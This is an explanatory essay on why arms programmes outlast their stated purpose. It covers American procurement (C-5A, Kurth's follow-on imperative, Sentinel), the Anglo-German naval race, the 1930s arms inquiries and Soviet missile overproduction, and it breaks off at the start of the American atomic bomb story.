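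Officials have their own reasons to go easy on contractors. An officer who manages a contract may retire in his early fifties, and the companies that most value his knowledge are the ones he has been supervising. He can be influenced without a bribe, just by noticing that colleagues who got on well with suppliers found good jobs, so the effect is hard to measure. The penalty for being difficult is easier to see. Ernest Fitzgerald, the Air Force cost analyst who confirmed the C-5A overrun to Congress in 1968, lost his job and spent years fighting to get it back.

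The Air Force eventually cut its order for the C-5A from 115 aircraft to 81. Production ended in 1974, but the following year Lockheed's Georgia plant received a contract to modify the planes, and in 1982 the government ordered 50 new ones.

### Why the next aircraft always looks cheap

Suppose an aircraft costs $20 billion to develop and $100 million each to build.

| Aircraft bought | Total cost | Average cost of each | Cost of one more |
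|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $40 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| 100 | $30 billion | $300 million | $100 million |
| 50 | $25 billion | $500 million | $100 million |

If a legislator cuts the order from 200 aircraft to 50, the government loses three-quarters of the aircraft but saves only three-eighths of the money. Newspapers will then report that the price per aircraft has risen from $200 million to $500 million, even though the factory is no less efficient. Supporters of the program can truthfully reply that each additional aircraft would cost only $100 million.

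Now suppose that each aircraft is worth $150 million to the country. A hundred of them are worth $15 billion, half of what they cost, so the government should not have started the programme. But once it has spent $16 billion on development, it needs only another $14 billion to get aircraft worth $15 billion, so it should finish. The government is right to ignore money it has already spent; its mistake was starting the programme, which a low estimate makes likely. If the managers say at every review that development needs just $4 billion more, the programme passes every time, and five such approvals add up to the whole $20 billion. A government that wants honest bids may therefore have to cancel an occasional programme that is worth finishing, so that companies stop counting on completion.

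The $100 million is itself optimistic, because it assumes steady production. Suppose the factory costs $1 billion a year to run whether it builds 20 aircraft or ten. At 20 a year, each aircraft's share of that is $50 million, half its price. If Congress halves the yearly order to ten, the share doubles to $100 million and each aircraft costs $150 million. Annual spending falls by only a quarter, from $2 billion to $1.5 billion, while the Air Force gets half as many aircraft.

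Spinney thought the Pentagon caused such stretch-outs itself. He wrote that in a typical five-year plan, the total budget would grow by 7% a year and operating costs by only 3%, so investment in new weapons would grow by 12%. If the total budget started at 100, investment would rise from 44 to 78 in five years. If the total instead grows by 3% a year and operating costs by 5%, investment reaches only 45. The Pentagon will then have started far more weapons than it can build at the planned rate. It slows production, which makes each weapon more expensive, and asks for a larger budget to catch up.

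### The follow-on imperative

James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, gave the 1977 hearings a different reason for continued buying. He proposed that a purchase often starts with the factory, although officially it starts when a military service decides that it needs a weapon, and the service then invites bids and picks the most cost-effective design. When one of the big aerospace production lines is about to run out of work, it gets a new major contract, usually for something similar to what it was already building but technically better. Kurth called this the follow-on imperative. Senior officers regard a large production line as a national resource, as do its managers, bankers and workers.

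His evidence was a chart of nine production lines from 1960 to 1977. These are some of the closest fits.

| Production line | Old work ends | New work begins |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | B-58 bomber, 1962 | F-111 fighter-bomber, development, 1962 |
| Vought | F-8 fighter, 1966 | A-7 attack aircraft, production, 1966 |
| Boeing | Minuteman missile, 1968 | Minuteman III, production, 1968 |
| Lockheed Missiles and Space | Polaris missile, 1968 | Poseidon, production, 1968 |
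| Lockheed-Georgia | C-141 transport, 1968 | C-5A, production, 1968 |
| McDonnell | F-4 fighter, 1972 | F-15, production, 1973 |

Kurth said the imperative could explain which production line got the work, and for what kind of weapon, in 15 of 17 major contracts. One objection is that a company with twenty years' experience building transports ought to win the next transport contract anyway. Kurth replied that for the F-111, the C-5A and the Apollo spacecraft, the technical board had chosen a company that was not already building a similar system, and higher officials had overruled the board.

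Three cases are limited evidence, and the officials could give other reasons for their decisions. Lockheed's bid for the C-5A was lower, and Robert McNamara preferred the General Dynamics F-111 because its Air Force and Navy versions had more parts in common. Kurth also defined follow-ons loosely. He counted the B-1 bomber as a delayed successor to the B-70, although the B-1 began six years after the B-70 ended.

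Kurth's forecasts are a better test because he made them before the outcomes were known. In 1977 he named four production lines about to run short of work: Rockwell, Boeing, Lockheed-Georgia and Vought. By 1982 Boeing had won the contract for an air-launched cruise missile, President Reagan had revived Rockwell's B-1 after President Carter cancelled its production, and Lockheed-Georgia had its order for new C-5s. Only Vought got no successor to its main aircraft. Three out of four is a good record, but some of the gaps between old and new work were much longer than the year or so Kurth had found typical.

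The pressure to buy more looks weaker over a longer period. The Mitchell Institute's *The Vanishing Arsenal of Airpower*, written before 2012, forecast that the C-17 transport line at Long Beach would close within a few years, leaving the United States with a single plant making military transports. The line closed in 2015, and no new transport followed it.

Officials buy weapons partly to avoid gaps in production, and sometimes say so. GAO reports that the Air Force plans to buy extra hypersonic cruise missiles to bridge the gap between building prototypes and a larger order that it hopes to start in fiscal 2027. It plans to buy them before flight tests have shown that the missile can do everything it is supposed to do. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* argues reasonably that production lines should be kept open because skilled workers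 who leave are hard to recruit again and cost more when they return. But this argument applies to almost any line at almost any time, so a minister can't use it to decide which ones to keep.

Kurth also described a "bail-out imperative", under which the government gives contracts or other help to a producer in financial trouble. He said General Dynamics lost so much on a commercial airliner that it needed the F-111 contract to avoid bankruptcy. Lockheed also needed help after losses on an airliner. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the aerospace industry, explains that the government feared both the economic damage of a large bankruptcy and the loss of a supplier it could not replace. In 1971 Congress guaranteed $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed, by 192 votes to 189 in the House and 49 to 48 in the Senate. The word "imperative" is too strong, since a few changed votes would have let the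 country's largest military contractor fail.

Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, similarly concluded that his own theory helped explain many decisions but worked poorly as a general explanation. He found that strategy and bureaucratic interests better explained why the United States put several warheads on each missile. His chart can show why Boeing built the Minuteman III, but not why it carried several warheads.

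### The iron triangle and the Pentagon as manager

In 1981 the American political scientist Gordon Adams used the phrase "iron triangle" for the relationship among the Pentagon, the contractors, and the members of Congress who sit on defence committees or represent districts with military work. Officers want the weapon, legislators want jobs for their voters, and companies want the order. All three groups share information and expertise that outsiders lack, so critics usually join the debate late and know less.

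The triangle lasts because a weapon's benefits are concentrated in a few places while its cost is spread across all taxpayers. Suppose a weapon costs $450 million a year and employs 2,000 people in one district. Split among 150 million taxpayers, that is $3 each. The workers and their families will remember how their representative voted, but hardly anyone will write to Congress about $3. If 300 members each protect one such weapon, though, the average taxpayer pays $900 a year. A representative who gives up her own district's weapon saves the average taxpayer there only $3 of that, and they still pay $897 for the others.

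Adams has since been sceptical about how much individual politicians achieve. During the 2020 election he criticised a senator who had claimed credit for contracts in her state. POGO's *The Bunker* (2020), a newsletter from an American watchdog group, quoted him as saying that politicians "take credit for what the military already plans and wants". If he is right, much of what looks like pressure from Congress is politicians taking credit for decisions already made.

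Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, placed even more of the control inside the Pentagon. In his *Address at U.S. Air Force Academy, Colorado* (1970), he argued that McNamara had replaced Eisenhower's loose network of buyers and sellers with what was in effect the head office of a single huge company. This "state-management" raised the capital, decided what to make and supervised prices, and the nominally private contractors behaved like its divisions. By Melman's figures, it controlled $44 billion of industrial operations in 1968. Its New York regional office had 3,600 staff, while Standard Oil of New Jersey ran a worldwide business from the same city with 3,000. He said that managers succeed by expanding what they manage, so the Pentagon would keep growing whether or not it made the country safer.

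Melman was right that contractors often do what the Pentagon tells them. His prediction of constant growth was less accurate, since the strategic budget was falling sharply when he made it. He also left out Congress, which sometimes funds weapons over the Pentagon's objections.

### Weapons the services did not ask for

In 2012 General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the Army had enough modern Abrams tanks and wanted to save money by pausing upgrades to older ones for a few years. The only plant that did the work was in Lima, Ohio, and its suppliers were in many other states. In a letter, 173 House members from both parties urged the defence secretary to keep production going, and Congress added more than $400 million for tanks over two budgets.

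The Navy had a similar experience with the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters. For 2019 it asked for one ship and Congress paid for three, at roughly half a billion dollars each. In 2022 the Navy asked to retire nine of the ships, some of which had been in service for less than three years, and Congress let it retire four.

A newer example shows why such cases need to be judged carefully. The Army is developing an engine for its Black Hawk and Apache helicopters, and in 2024 it cancelled a third aircraft that was supposed to use the same engine. The president requested no money for the engine in the fiscal 2026 budget, and programme officials told GAO that the manufacturer, General Electric, would have to stop work that year. Congress provided $175 million. General Electric expects to exceed its planned costs, and production is about three years late. But the Army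 still flies both helicopters in large numbers, and programme officials wanted to finish the engine, so Congress may have been right to fund it.

All three cases pass part of the persistence test, since the money continued after the responsible service or the White House had stopped asking for it. They do badly on the preference test because the legislators who added the money got what they wanted, so the people who benefited were steering the spending.

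### Sentinel

The Air Force's Sentinel missile is the most expensive current example. It is supposed to replace the Minuteman III, the last missile in Boeing's row of Kurth's chart. The contractor is Northrop Grumman. The chairman of its predecessor told Congress in 1977 that suppliers should be bound by firm prices, but the government pays Sentinel's development costs plus an incentive fee.

In January 2024 the Pentagon told Congress that Sentinel had breached a legal limit on cost growth. Defense One (2026) reports that the estimated cost had risen by 81%, largely because the Air Force had found it could not reuse the Minuteman silos. American law requires the Pentagon to end a programme after such a breach unless it certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. The Pentagon certified Sentinel in July 2024, at an estimated cost of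 about $141 billion. According to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026), it also withdrew the programme's approval for full development and the accompanying cost and schedule targets.

Two years later the Air Force still had no dependable estimate. GAO's annual review found that four of Sentinel's 15 critical technologies were mature, that programmers had written about 18% of the software, and that several missile parts had shown problems in ground tests. The Air Force hopes to regain approval for full development in December 2026. None of this seems to threaten Sentinel's funding. Dale White, the official in charge, told reporters in February 2026 that he didn't "foresee any funding challenges".

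POGO's *Sleepwalking into Nuclear Arms Race with Russia* had predicted something like this for the whole American nuclear modernisation. It called the trillion-dollar estimate front-loaded, or too low at the outset, and warned that subcontracts in hundreds of districts would make the programme unstoppable. Sentinel's cost growth fits that account, but the missile also has support from leaders who want land-based missiles and think the Minuteman is too old, which makes it state policy. The low estimate mattered because the higher cost emerged late. Officials approved the missile in 2020 at about $78 billion. By the time they had to choose again, at $141 billion, the Minuteman was four years older and any alternative would have had to start from the beginning.

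### A giant that nobody rescued

Being large and well connected did not secure new orders for Curtiss-Wright, which made aircraft and engines. Only General Motors received more in production contracts during the Second World War. The political scientist Eugene Gholz described the company's later decline in a study published in 2000. The Air Force cancelled its last fighter in 1948, and Curtiss-Wright stopped building complete aircraft. In the 1950s its jet engines fell behind those of its competitors. The services bought the better engines and let Curtiss-Wright shrink into a much smaller supplier of components.

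Gholz concluded that the services' judgement of what they needed had mattered more than Curtiss-Wright's political influence. This is good evidence against the strongest claims about the military-industrial complex's power. It is less reassuring about the present, because the Air Force of 1948 could lose Curtiss-Wright and still choose from about a dozen other aircraft makers. There are now five large contractors, and losing one could leave the Air Force with a single bidder.

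Statistical studies of Congress also find less contractor influence than the famous cases suggest. Most find that military work in a member's district has no systematic effect on the member's support for defence spending, as Rebecca Thorpe notes in *The American Warfare State* (2014). She argues that they should have measured how far the local economy relies on military industry, because a billion dollars matters less in Los Angeles than in a county with one big employer. When she took this into account, she found a strong interest in continued spending among a crucial subset of members. The work of Park and colleagues suggests another reason for the weak results. A study that records only where prime contracts go will misjudge which districts benefit, and such errors tend to hide a real effect.

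### How much, or which ones?

On this evidence, industry and its allies in Congress have much more influence over which weapons the United States buys, and for how long, than over the size of the defence budget. The money added for Abrams tanks was less than 0.05% of American defence spending in those two years, and the two extra Littoral Combat Ships added less than 0.2% to one year's budget. Contractors also failed to prevent the fall in strategic spending that Wohlstetter documented, although they had a strong incentive to try.

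Existing weapons commitments indirectly affect the total defense budget. GAO reports that the Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion developing and buying its costliest weapons. A president who wants a smaller budget has to break some of those commitments or cut training and spare parts. Cutting training and spare parts is easier, because no town's economy depends on a future training exercise. Spinney complained that the forces shrink while the budget stays high.

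By the exit test, most of these programmes have not escaped control. Congress could have let the tank line close, though that would have angered voters in Ohio, and the president could have vetoed the money. Carter cancelled production of the B-1, which shows that a president can stop a major weapon. But Rockwell still had the design, the test aircraft and most of the people who knew how to build them, so Carter's successor needed only to place a new order to restart the programme.

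## Is private profit what drives arms industries?

Private profit is an obvious possible explanation for the American programmes. Lockheed, Boeing and their competitors belong to shareholders, who earn more when the government buys more weapons. In the 1930s many people in Britain and the United States believed that such companies had helped to cause the First World War, and both countries held public inquiries. If private profit were the main reason arms industries are hard to restrain, an industry without private owners should have been easier to restrain. The Soviet Union had one for some seventy years. The country also lacked free elections, a free press and meaningful prices, so comparing it with the United States doesn't isolate the effect of private ownership. The comparison can still show whether an arms industry needs private profit to outgrow what its customers want.

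### Admirals, shipyards and voters

In *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), the historian William McNeill traces Britain's side of the naval race with Germany from 1884. That year a newspaper campaign, using information from a naval captain, John Fisher, persuaded much of the public that the Royal Navy had fallen behind. Trade was bad, shipyards were short of work, and Parliament voted extra money. A reform the same year gave the vote to many working men who paid no income tax. These men could get jobs from naval contracts that richer people paid for, so taxpayers' opposition to naval spending carried less weight.

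Until the later 1880s, the state-owned arsenal at Woolwich made most of the British Navy's heavy guns. The Admiralty, which ran the Navy, then won the freedom to buy from private firms what Woolwich could not supply quickly enough. The firms built workshops that only warship orders could keep busy. According to *Armaments Firms, the State*, the Admiralty normally bought by competitive tender from a list of approved firms but worked increasingly closely with the largest of them, and it could not simply dictate terms even though it was the main buyer.

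McNeill called the technical side of this "command technology". Earlier inventors had mostly brought their devices to sceptical officers. Now officers described the weapon they wanted, such as a gun that could fire fast enough to stop a torpedo boat, and firms worked out how to make it. A successful weapon made older ships obsolete, including Britain's own. British firms also sold abroad, so foreign navies soon had the new weapon too, and the Admiralty could point to those navies when it asked for more money. Nobody planned the whole sequence, but everyone involved could give a sensible reason for the next step.

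Only some of these people were after profit. Fisher wanted a stronger fleet and a career, and navies often quarrelled with their suppliers. Katherine Epstein traces the origins of the military-industrial complex to the development of torpedoes before 1914 and describes fierce disputes over who owned the inventions.

### A fleet fixed by law

Germany's naval build-up began in the government. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Navy Office from 1897, wanted a fleet large enough to make Britain hesitate to fight it. The navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled that to 38. The laws also fixed the age at which each ship had to be replaced, so the Reichstag, the German parliament, could not easily refuse a ship in any particular year. This wrote into law the kind of follow-on orders that American companies could only hope for. A supplement in 1908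 cut a battleship's official life from 25 years to 20, which raised the rate of building to four large ships a year until 1911.

Krupp, the steel and arms company in Essen, gained a great deal from Germany's naval buildup. It made the navy's heavy guns and much of its armour, and it gave money to the Navy League, which campaigned for a bigger fleet. But Tirpitz fought Krupp over the price of armour, because overpaying for steel left him less money for ships. Krupp could make the fleet more popular and more expensive, but Tirpitz and the Kaiser decided to build it for their own reasons, including prestige. Sondhaus quotes a West German politician who said in 1957 that atomic weapons were the mark of a world power, as battleships had been for Tirpitz and the Kaiser.

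### Mulliner and the eight dreadnoughts

In late 1908 the Admiralty received reports that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published programme. These were dreadnoughts, a larger and more heavily gunned type that Britain had introduced in 1906 and that made every older battleship second-rate. Yards were reportedly collecting materials in November for ships they were not due to start until April. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, gives the numbers that frightened ministers, and the last row of the table shows what happened.

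| Dreadnoughts, including battle cruisers, by spring 1912 | Number |
|---|---|
| Germany, by its published programme | 13 |
| Germany, if the reports were right | 17 |
| Germany, at the very worst | 21 |
| Britain, as then planned | 18 |
| Germany, in service when the time came | 9 |

Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts the year before. The opposition campaigned on the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". In the Liberal cabinet, David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill thought four were enough. Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six, the economisers had offered four, and they had compromised on eight. Formally, Parliament funded four ships, with four more to follow if necessary. In July 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Navy, committed the government to the second four, mainly because Austria-Hungary and Italy were starting to build dreadnoughts.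 Britain built all eight, two of them in the Navy's own dockyards.

Many accounts cast Herbert Mulliner as the villain. He managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made naval guns and their mountings, the heavy machinery that holds and turns them. In May 1906 he told the Admiralty, through a general at the War Office, that Krupp was greatly enlarging its gun works. This mattered because a shipyard could finish a dreadnought's hull sooner than an ordnance factory could finish its gun mountings. That year Britain's naval attaché in Berlin reported that six German yards could each complete an 18,000-ton battleship in two years if ordered to hurry, but they could do so only if Krupp kept pace.

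Mulliner had an obvious motive. According to Hansard, McKenna told the Commons on 26 July 1909 that only three British firms could make mountings for the largest battleships, and Mulliner's was one of them. Arming All Sides says in *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* that Mulliner was worried about low naval budgets and slack work at Coventry, and that Churchill later admitted the claims were entirely false.

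Churchill admitted only that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts. Krupp's expansion was real. Seligmann found that the company spent more than 28 million marks between 1903 and 1908 enlarging its Essen works, which grew by about five acres a year. It also gave tours to foreign officers, who could see the construction. John Jellicoe, a senior admiral, noted in 1909 that the Admiralty had known about the expansion in 1905, before Mulliner wrote. The Ashburton Guardian's *British Naval Affairs* (1909) reported that McKenna, speaking in the Commons that June, dated the Admiralty's knowledge to early 1906. When Mulliner's letter arrived, the Controller of the Navy wrote on it that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable".

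The Admiralty was also urging industry to expand. According to Hansard for 5 April 1909, it asked one gun-mounting firm in November 1908 how it could increase output, and after further talks with the government two firms began extending their plants in February. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that arms makers tricked a reluctant navy. Mulliner gained little from the affair. He took his complaints to the newspapers in August 1909 and lost his job, and the company replaced him with the admiral who had been the Navy's director of ordnance.

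The ministers mistakenly inferred what Germany would do from what it could do. Tirpitz did promise two ships to private yards some months early, which he said was to get a better price, but the yards did not deliver them early. Seligmann thinks historians have been too quick to treat the intelligence as flimsy. Some historians have suggested that the Admiralty used the German threat to enlarge its budget. These views could both be right, since the Admiralty could have believed the intelligence and also used it to get more money.

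The two countries differ on the preference test. Most British ministers would have liked fewer ships on both sides, and Britain proposed limits several times. The German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also wanted an agreement, but Tirpitz and the Kaiser cared more about the fleet. The countries also differ on the exit test. A British government that let Germany catch up would have risked the country's security and the next election. Germany could tolerate the consequences of leaving the race, and to a large extent it did leave. From 1912 it started only two or three large ships a year and put most of its extra money into the army. Krupp did not prevent this, and it could also sell guns to the army. The four British ships that McKenna justified by pointing to Austria-Hungary and Italy partly meet the persistence test, but there was still a rival fleet across the North Sea. The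 race looks like German state policy and a British response to it, with private firms raising the price of the ships and adding to the alarm.

### The inquiries of the 1930s

After the First World War, critics called arms makers "merchants of death". In 1934 the US Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, which questioned some 200 witnesses over the next two years. It could also demand company files, and these showed that companies had bribed foreign officials, particularly in Latin America and China. The American submarine maker Electric Boat had agreed with Vickers of Britain to divide up the world's markets. Shipbuilders' bids for US Navy contracts showed strong signs of collusion.

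The committee did not conclude that arms makers had started the war. It reported that the evidence did not show that wars had begun solely because of arms makers, but added that wars rarely have a single cause. Four of the seven senators, Nye among them, wanted the government to own the plants that made warships, guns, armour and powder. The other three preferred strict regulation.

A British Royal Commission under Sir John Bankes, a retired judge, held its own hearings in 1935 and 1936 and re-examined Mulliner's case, among many others. The commissioners did not find the gravest charges proved and unanimously rejected a state monopoly, partly because private firms gave the country spare capacity in wartime. But they thought the government should take full responsibility for the industry, limit its peacetime profits and license its exports much more strictly. By then Britain was rearming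 against Germany, and ministers adopted little of this.

Most later historians accept that arms makers paid bribes, fixed prices and sold to all sides, but few accept that they caused the First World War or decided how much governments spent on weapons. The inquiries are reasonably good evidence against those last two claims, because Nye badly wanted to find more than he did, although subpoenas couldn't uncover influence that was never written down. Neither inquiry could compare private firms with a large state-owned arms industry. By the 1970s such a comparison was possible, but only for people with access to the Soviet defence ministries.

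### An industry without shareholders

The Soviet state owned every weapons factory, laboratory and design office, so no manager could legally grow rich by selling missiles.

| Body | What it did |
|---|---|
| Design bureaus | Each developed its own line of weapons under a chief designer, whose name it usually carried |
| Eight to ten defence-industry ministries | Ran the factories and most of the bureaus; the Ministry of General Machine Building made strategic missiles |
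| Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) | Coordinated the ministries and prepared decisions on what to develop and produce |
| Defence Industry Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee | Supervised all of this for the party |
| Ministry of Defence, including the General Staff | Planned for war and used the weapons |
| Defence Council | Brought the top leaders together about three times a year to approve large decisions |

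Stalin put Dmitri Ustinov in charge of armaments production in 1941, when Ustinov was 32. From 1965 he oversaw the Soviet defence industry for the Central Committee, and in 1976 he became Minister of Defence. The industry's most powerful representative now ran the ministry that bought its weapons. One general recalled that officers felt they "had been taken over by the enemy".

That remark comes from a study by BDM, an American contractor working for the Pentagon. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) published the interviews behind it, which John Hines, a former US Army officer, conducted mostly in the early 1990s. He interviewed 22 former Soviet officers, officials and analysts and seven Americans. The Soviet witnesses included a chief of the General Staff, officers from the missile forces, a longtime aide to Ustinov, a senior adviser in the Defence Industry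 Department and the head of the main missile research institute. Hines also used the interviews for his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995).

He asked everyone the same questions where he could, tried to see people alone to avoid hearing a group story, and re-interviewed the best-informed over several years. Hines and colleagues still acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence. Many witnesses distrusted tape recorders, so some records are summaries that the interviewer wrote from notes or memory. The archives for the years after 1963 were closed, which left little to check the testimony against. The witnesses had also just seen their country collapse, and the officers among them had a strong motive to blame the industrialists. Evidence from the industrial side is therefore more valuable, and some of the most damaging evidence came from Vitalii Kataev, the adviser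 in the Defence Industry Department.

### "How will I feed the working class?"

Kataev described how Aleksandr Makarov, who ran a huge missile factory in Dnepropetrovsk, visited Ustinov and asked him to take a few dozen more heavy missiles. The forces already had all they could use. When Ustinov asked what he would do with them, Makarov replied, "But if you don't, how will I feed the working class?" and Ustinov took the missiles.

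The stockpiles suggest that this was not a one-off. According to Kataev, a submarine needed about one and a half sets of missiles, allowing for spares, but the navy at times held four, five or eight sets of some types. An analyst from the missile forces' own institute, writing in the army newspaper in 1991, cited 1979 research that found ten times as many missiles in storage as the forces needed for alert duty. He wrote that industry had delivered the surplus on its own initiative, without orders from the Ministry of Defence. His article is independent of Hines's interviews.

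The forces also had far more kinds of missile than they wanted. One general counted as many as twelve types of intercontinental missile in the field at once. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the missile forces' science committee, repeatedly proposed cutting the number to two or three. Ustinov refused because that would have eliminated jobs.

A meeting near Yalta in July 1969 shows how missile types multiplied. Some 50 or 60 ministers, generals and designers gathered to settle a long-term missile programme. Vladimir Chelomei offered a missile with six warheads and a poorly protected silo. Mikhail Iangel's carried four warheads but was more likely to survive an attack. The choice depended on whether the country expected to fire first, and so needed more warheads, or to fire second, and so needed missiles that would survive. Defence Minister Andrei Grechko backed Chelomei, while Ustinov and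 the president of the Academy of Sciences backed Iangel. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told the latter two to draft a compromise, and they recommended building both missiles. Grechko left his country house by the back door when an official came for his signature, and stayed away for several hours.

Kalashnikov thought this was ruinous. By his figures, the Soviet Union made 540 to 570 missiles a year from 1969, about twice the American number. Yet only one military communications cable connected Moscow with the Far East, and he calculated that after an all-out American strike, the country could launch only 2% of its missiles. Another cable would have added more to Soviet security than a hundred more missiles, but no large factory depended on laying it.

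Industry was also slow to supply things that the forces did want. The Ministry of Radio Industry long resisted making scrambled communications for the navy. Even after an admiral had shadowed an American fleet on manoeuvres without picking up any of its radio traffic, getting the change through took what Kalashnikov called a titanic battle.

### What did the managers want?

The Soviet planned economy gave managers reasons to behave like this. Suppose a manager earns a monthly bonus of 30% of his salary whenever the factory meets its target. Changing to a new missile stops production for six months, so he loses six bonuses, and he may be blamed if the new design fails. The ministry pays for the old missile whether or not anyone needs it, so he loses nothing by continuing to make it. His best choice is to make more of the old model and ask for a slightly higher target next year, which brings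 more workers and materials.

Targets are only part of the explanation. A larger ministry gave its minister more influence in the Central Committee. Defence work brought better pay, scarce goods and the best graduates. Large plants often provided their workers' housing, clinics and nurseries, so an order could support a whole town, and a state that claimed to have abolished unemployment would have found it hard to lay those workers off. Hines concludes in his thesis that the Soviet build-up happened mainly because industry, particularly designers, tried to keep production stable.

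Careers, budgets and plan targets can therefore drive an arms industry much as profit does, but with somewhat different effects. A private company usually gains from a more advanced weapon, because it can charge more for it. That is one reason American industry tended to sell complex weapons, while Soviet industry pushed for long runs of whatever it was already making. Private ownership also makes it easier to let a supplier decline, as the American services did with Curtiss-Wright, whereas Soviet leaders at Yalta let neither design bureau lose.

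Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, which he dictated in retirement, describe how generals in both the United States and the Soviet Union got money by citing the other country's programmes. During Khrushchev's visit to the United States in 1959, Eisenhower told him that when he refused his commanders money for a programme, they would say they had reliable information that the Soviet Union was already paying for one like it, and he would give in. Khrushchev replied that the same thing happened in Moscow. His officers would say that the Americans were developing a system, he would tell them there was no money, and in the end he would give it to them.

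The story rests on the memory of a man who liked telling stories, and both leaders had an interest in sounding more reasonable than their generals. Khrushchev also had more control than he claimed. He cut artillery and surface ships heavily in 1959 and 1960 and often cancelled weapons early in development. Still, in the account, each side's generals used the other's programmes to win arguments at home, and Soviet evidence from later years is similar. Sergei Blagovolin, a defence economist, told Hines that as a young analyst in about 1971 he had worked on an estimate that American industry, once mobilised, could make 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. Officials used the estimate to justify Soviet programmes through the 1970s and 1980s. Kataev said that intelligence reaching the leadership always leaned towards the largest possible threat.

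### Biological weapons after the ban

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons and came into force in 1975. The United States had already given up its germ weapons. The Soviet government greatly expanded its programme instead of closing it. In 1973 and 1974 it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he emigrated in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

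Part of the pressure came from scientists. Stalin's government had nearly destroyed Soviet genetics, and by 1970 the country was far behind in molecular biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young and ambitious vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, told the leadership that the new biology could produce new weapons. This gave a field that had struggled for money access to military funding. Eisenhower had feared both that money would control science and that scientists would control policy, and it is difficult to say which fear this case supports.

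The programme seems to pass the persistence test easily, since it grew most after the rival had stopped and a treaty had banned the weapons. But many Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so for them the original reason remained. The preference test is harder still, because most of the government, including many of the diplomats who defended Soviet compliance, did not know about the programme and so had no view of it. Secrecy may have protected it from their objections. Those who did know were mostly the leaders who approved the money and the people who spent it. Some of the scientists had doubts, and one institute director defected in 1989, but there is little sign that most of those who knew wanted to stop.

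### Did the leaders simply want the weapons?

Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the BDM study, was not persuaded by Hines's argument about industry, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). There is a good case that Soviet leaders got roughly the forces they wanted.

Much of that case comes from Hines's own witnesses. They said the Soviet Union sought nuclear superiority because it believed that only a clear Soviet lead would be stable. The memory of Germany's surprise attack in 1941 made large reserves look prudent. Grechko, the industry's customer until 1976, wanted as many missiles and warheads as possible. Although Kataev described waste, he also said that the army and industry had a common interest in building more powerful systems in greater numbers. And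 the Central Committee once ordered new short-range nuclear weapons for Europe even though the General Staff had already accepted a study showing that even light nuclear use would halt an offensive.

Khrushchev's cancellations support the same conclusion, since they show that a determined leader could say no, though Brezhnev mostly chose not to. According to two senior officials of the time, Brezhnev barely functioned after his heart attack in 1976, and Politburo meetings consisted largely of compliments and rubber-stamping. If that is right, the later build-up owed more to a lack of decisions than to a deliberate choice, but the leaders had already made many of the big decisions by then, including the one at Yalta.

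The most convincing account probably separates the types of Soviet weapons from their numbers. Almost all the witnesses said that new Soviet technology, such as multiple warheads, was a response to American technology. They attributed the numbers, and the habit of never ending anything, mainly to industry. This is nearly the opposite of the American pattern, in which companies had more influence over which weapons the government bought than over the size of the budget. The elected Congress did favours for local factories, but it still voted on a total each year. Soviet leaders had no comparable process that forced someone to state what the missiles cost, and for most of the period they did not really know.

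Surplus missile production comes closest to escape by the three tests. It passes the persistence test because it continued with no military use. The result of the exit test is mixed. A factory director who stopped asking for orders would have harmed his workers and changed nothing, and an officer who complained would have lost to the VPK. Brezhnev could have stopped it, but at some risk. His colleagues had removed Khrushchev in 1964 partly for his habit of upsetting powerful institutions, and they seem to have chosen Brezhnev because he would leave them alone. Surplus production fails the preference test. The General Staff wanted fewer types of missile and better quality, but it isn't clear that it wanted a smaller force, and the industrialists who ran the system were getting what they wanted. The people who gained from the production were therefore steering it, though they gained status,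 security and full employment rather than private profit.

Nye and his allies hoped public ownership would remove the motive to sell arms. Judging by the Soviet evidence, it would have removed the shareholders, but managers, workers and towns would still have had most of their reasons to want more orders.

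## Why did the American nuclear build-up outrun the reasons given for it?

Soviet missile managers mostly got what they wanted, but several of the Americans who built or planned for nuclear weapons later said they regretted their work, and some objected at the time. Between 1939 and 1961, the United States built an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb, raced to deploy long-range bombers and missiles, and wrote a plan for firing thousands of weapons at once. Officials justified each step by what an enemy was doing or might do. They were sometimes wrong about the enemy, but the work usually continued after they learned of the mistake.

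### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the winter before. It peaked in June 1942, when Arthur Compton, head of the American project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had seen no intelligence on German work and assumed that German physicists knew what his own physicists knew. He was also arguing for faster work at home.

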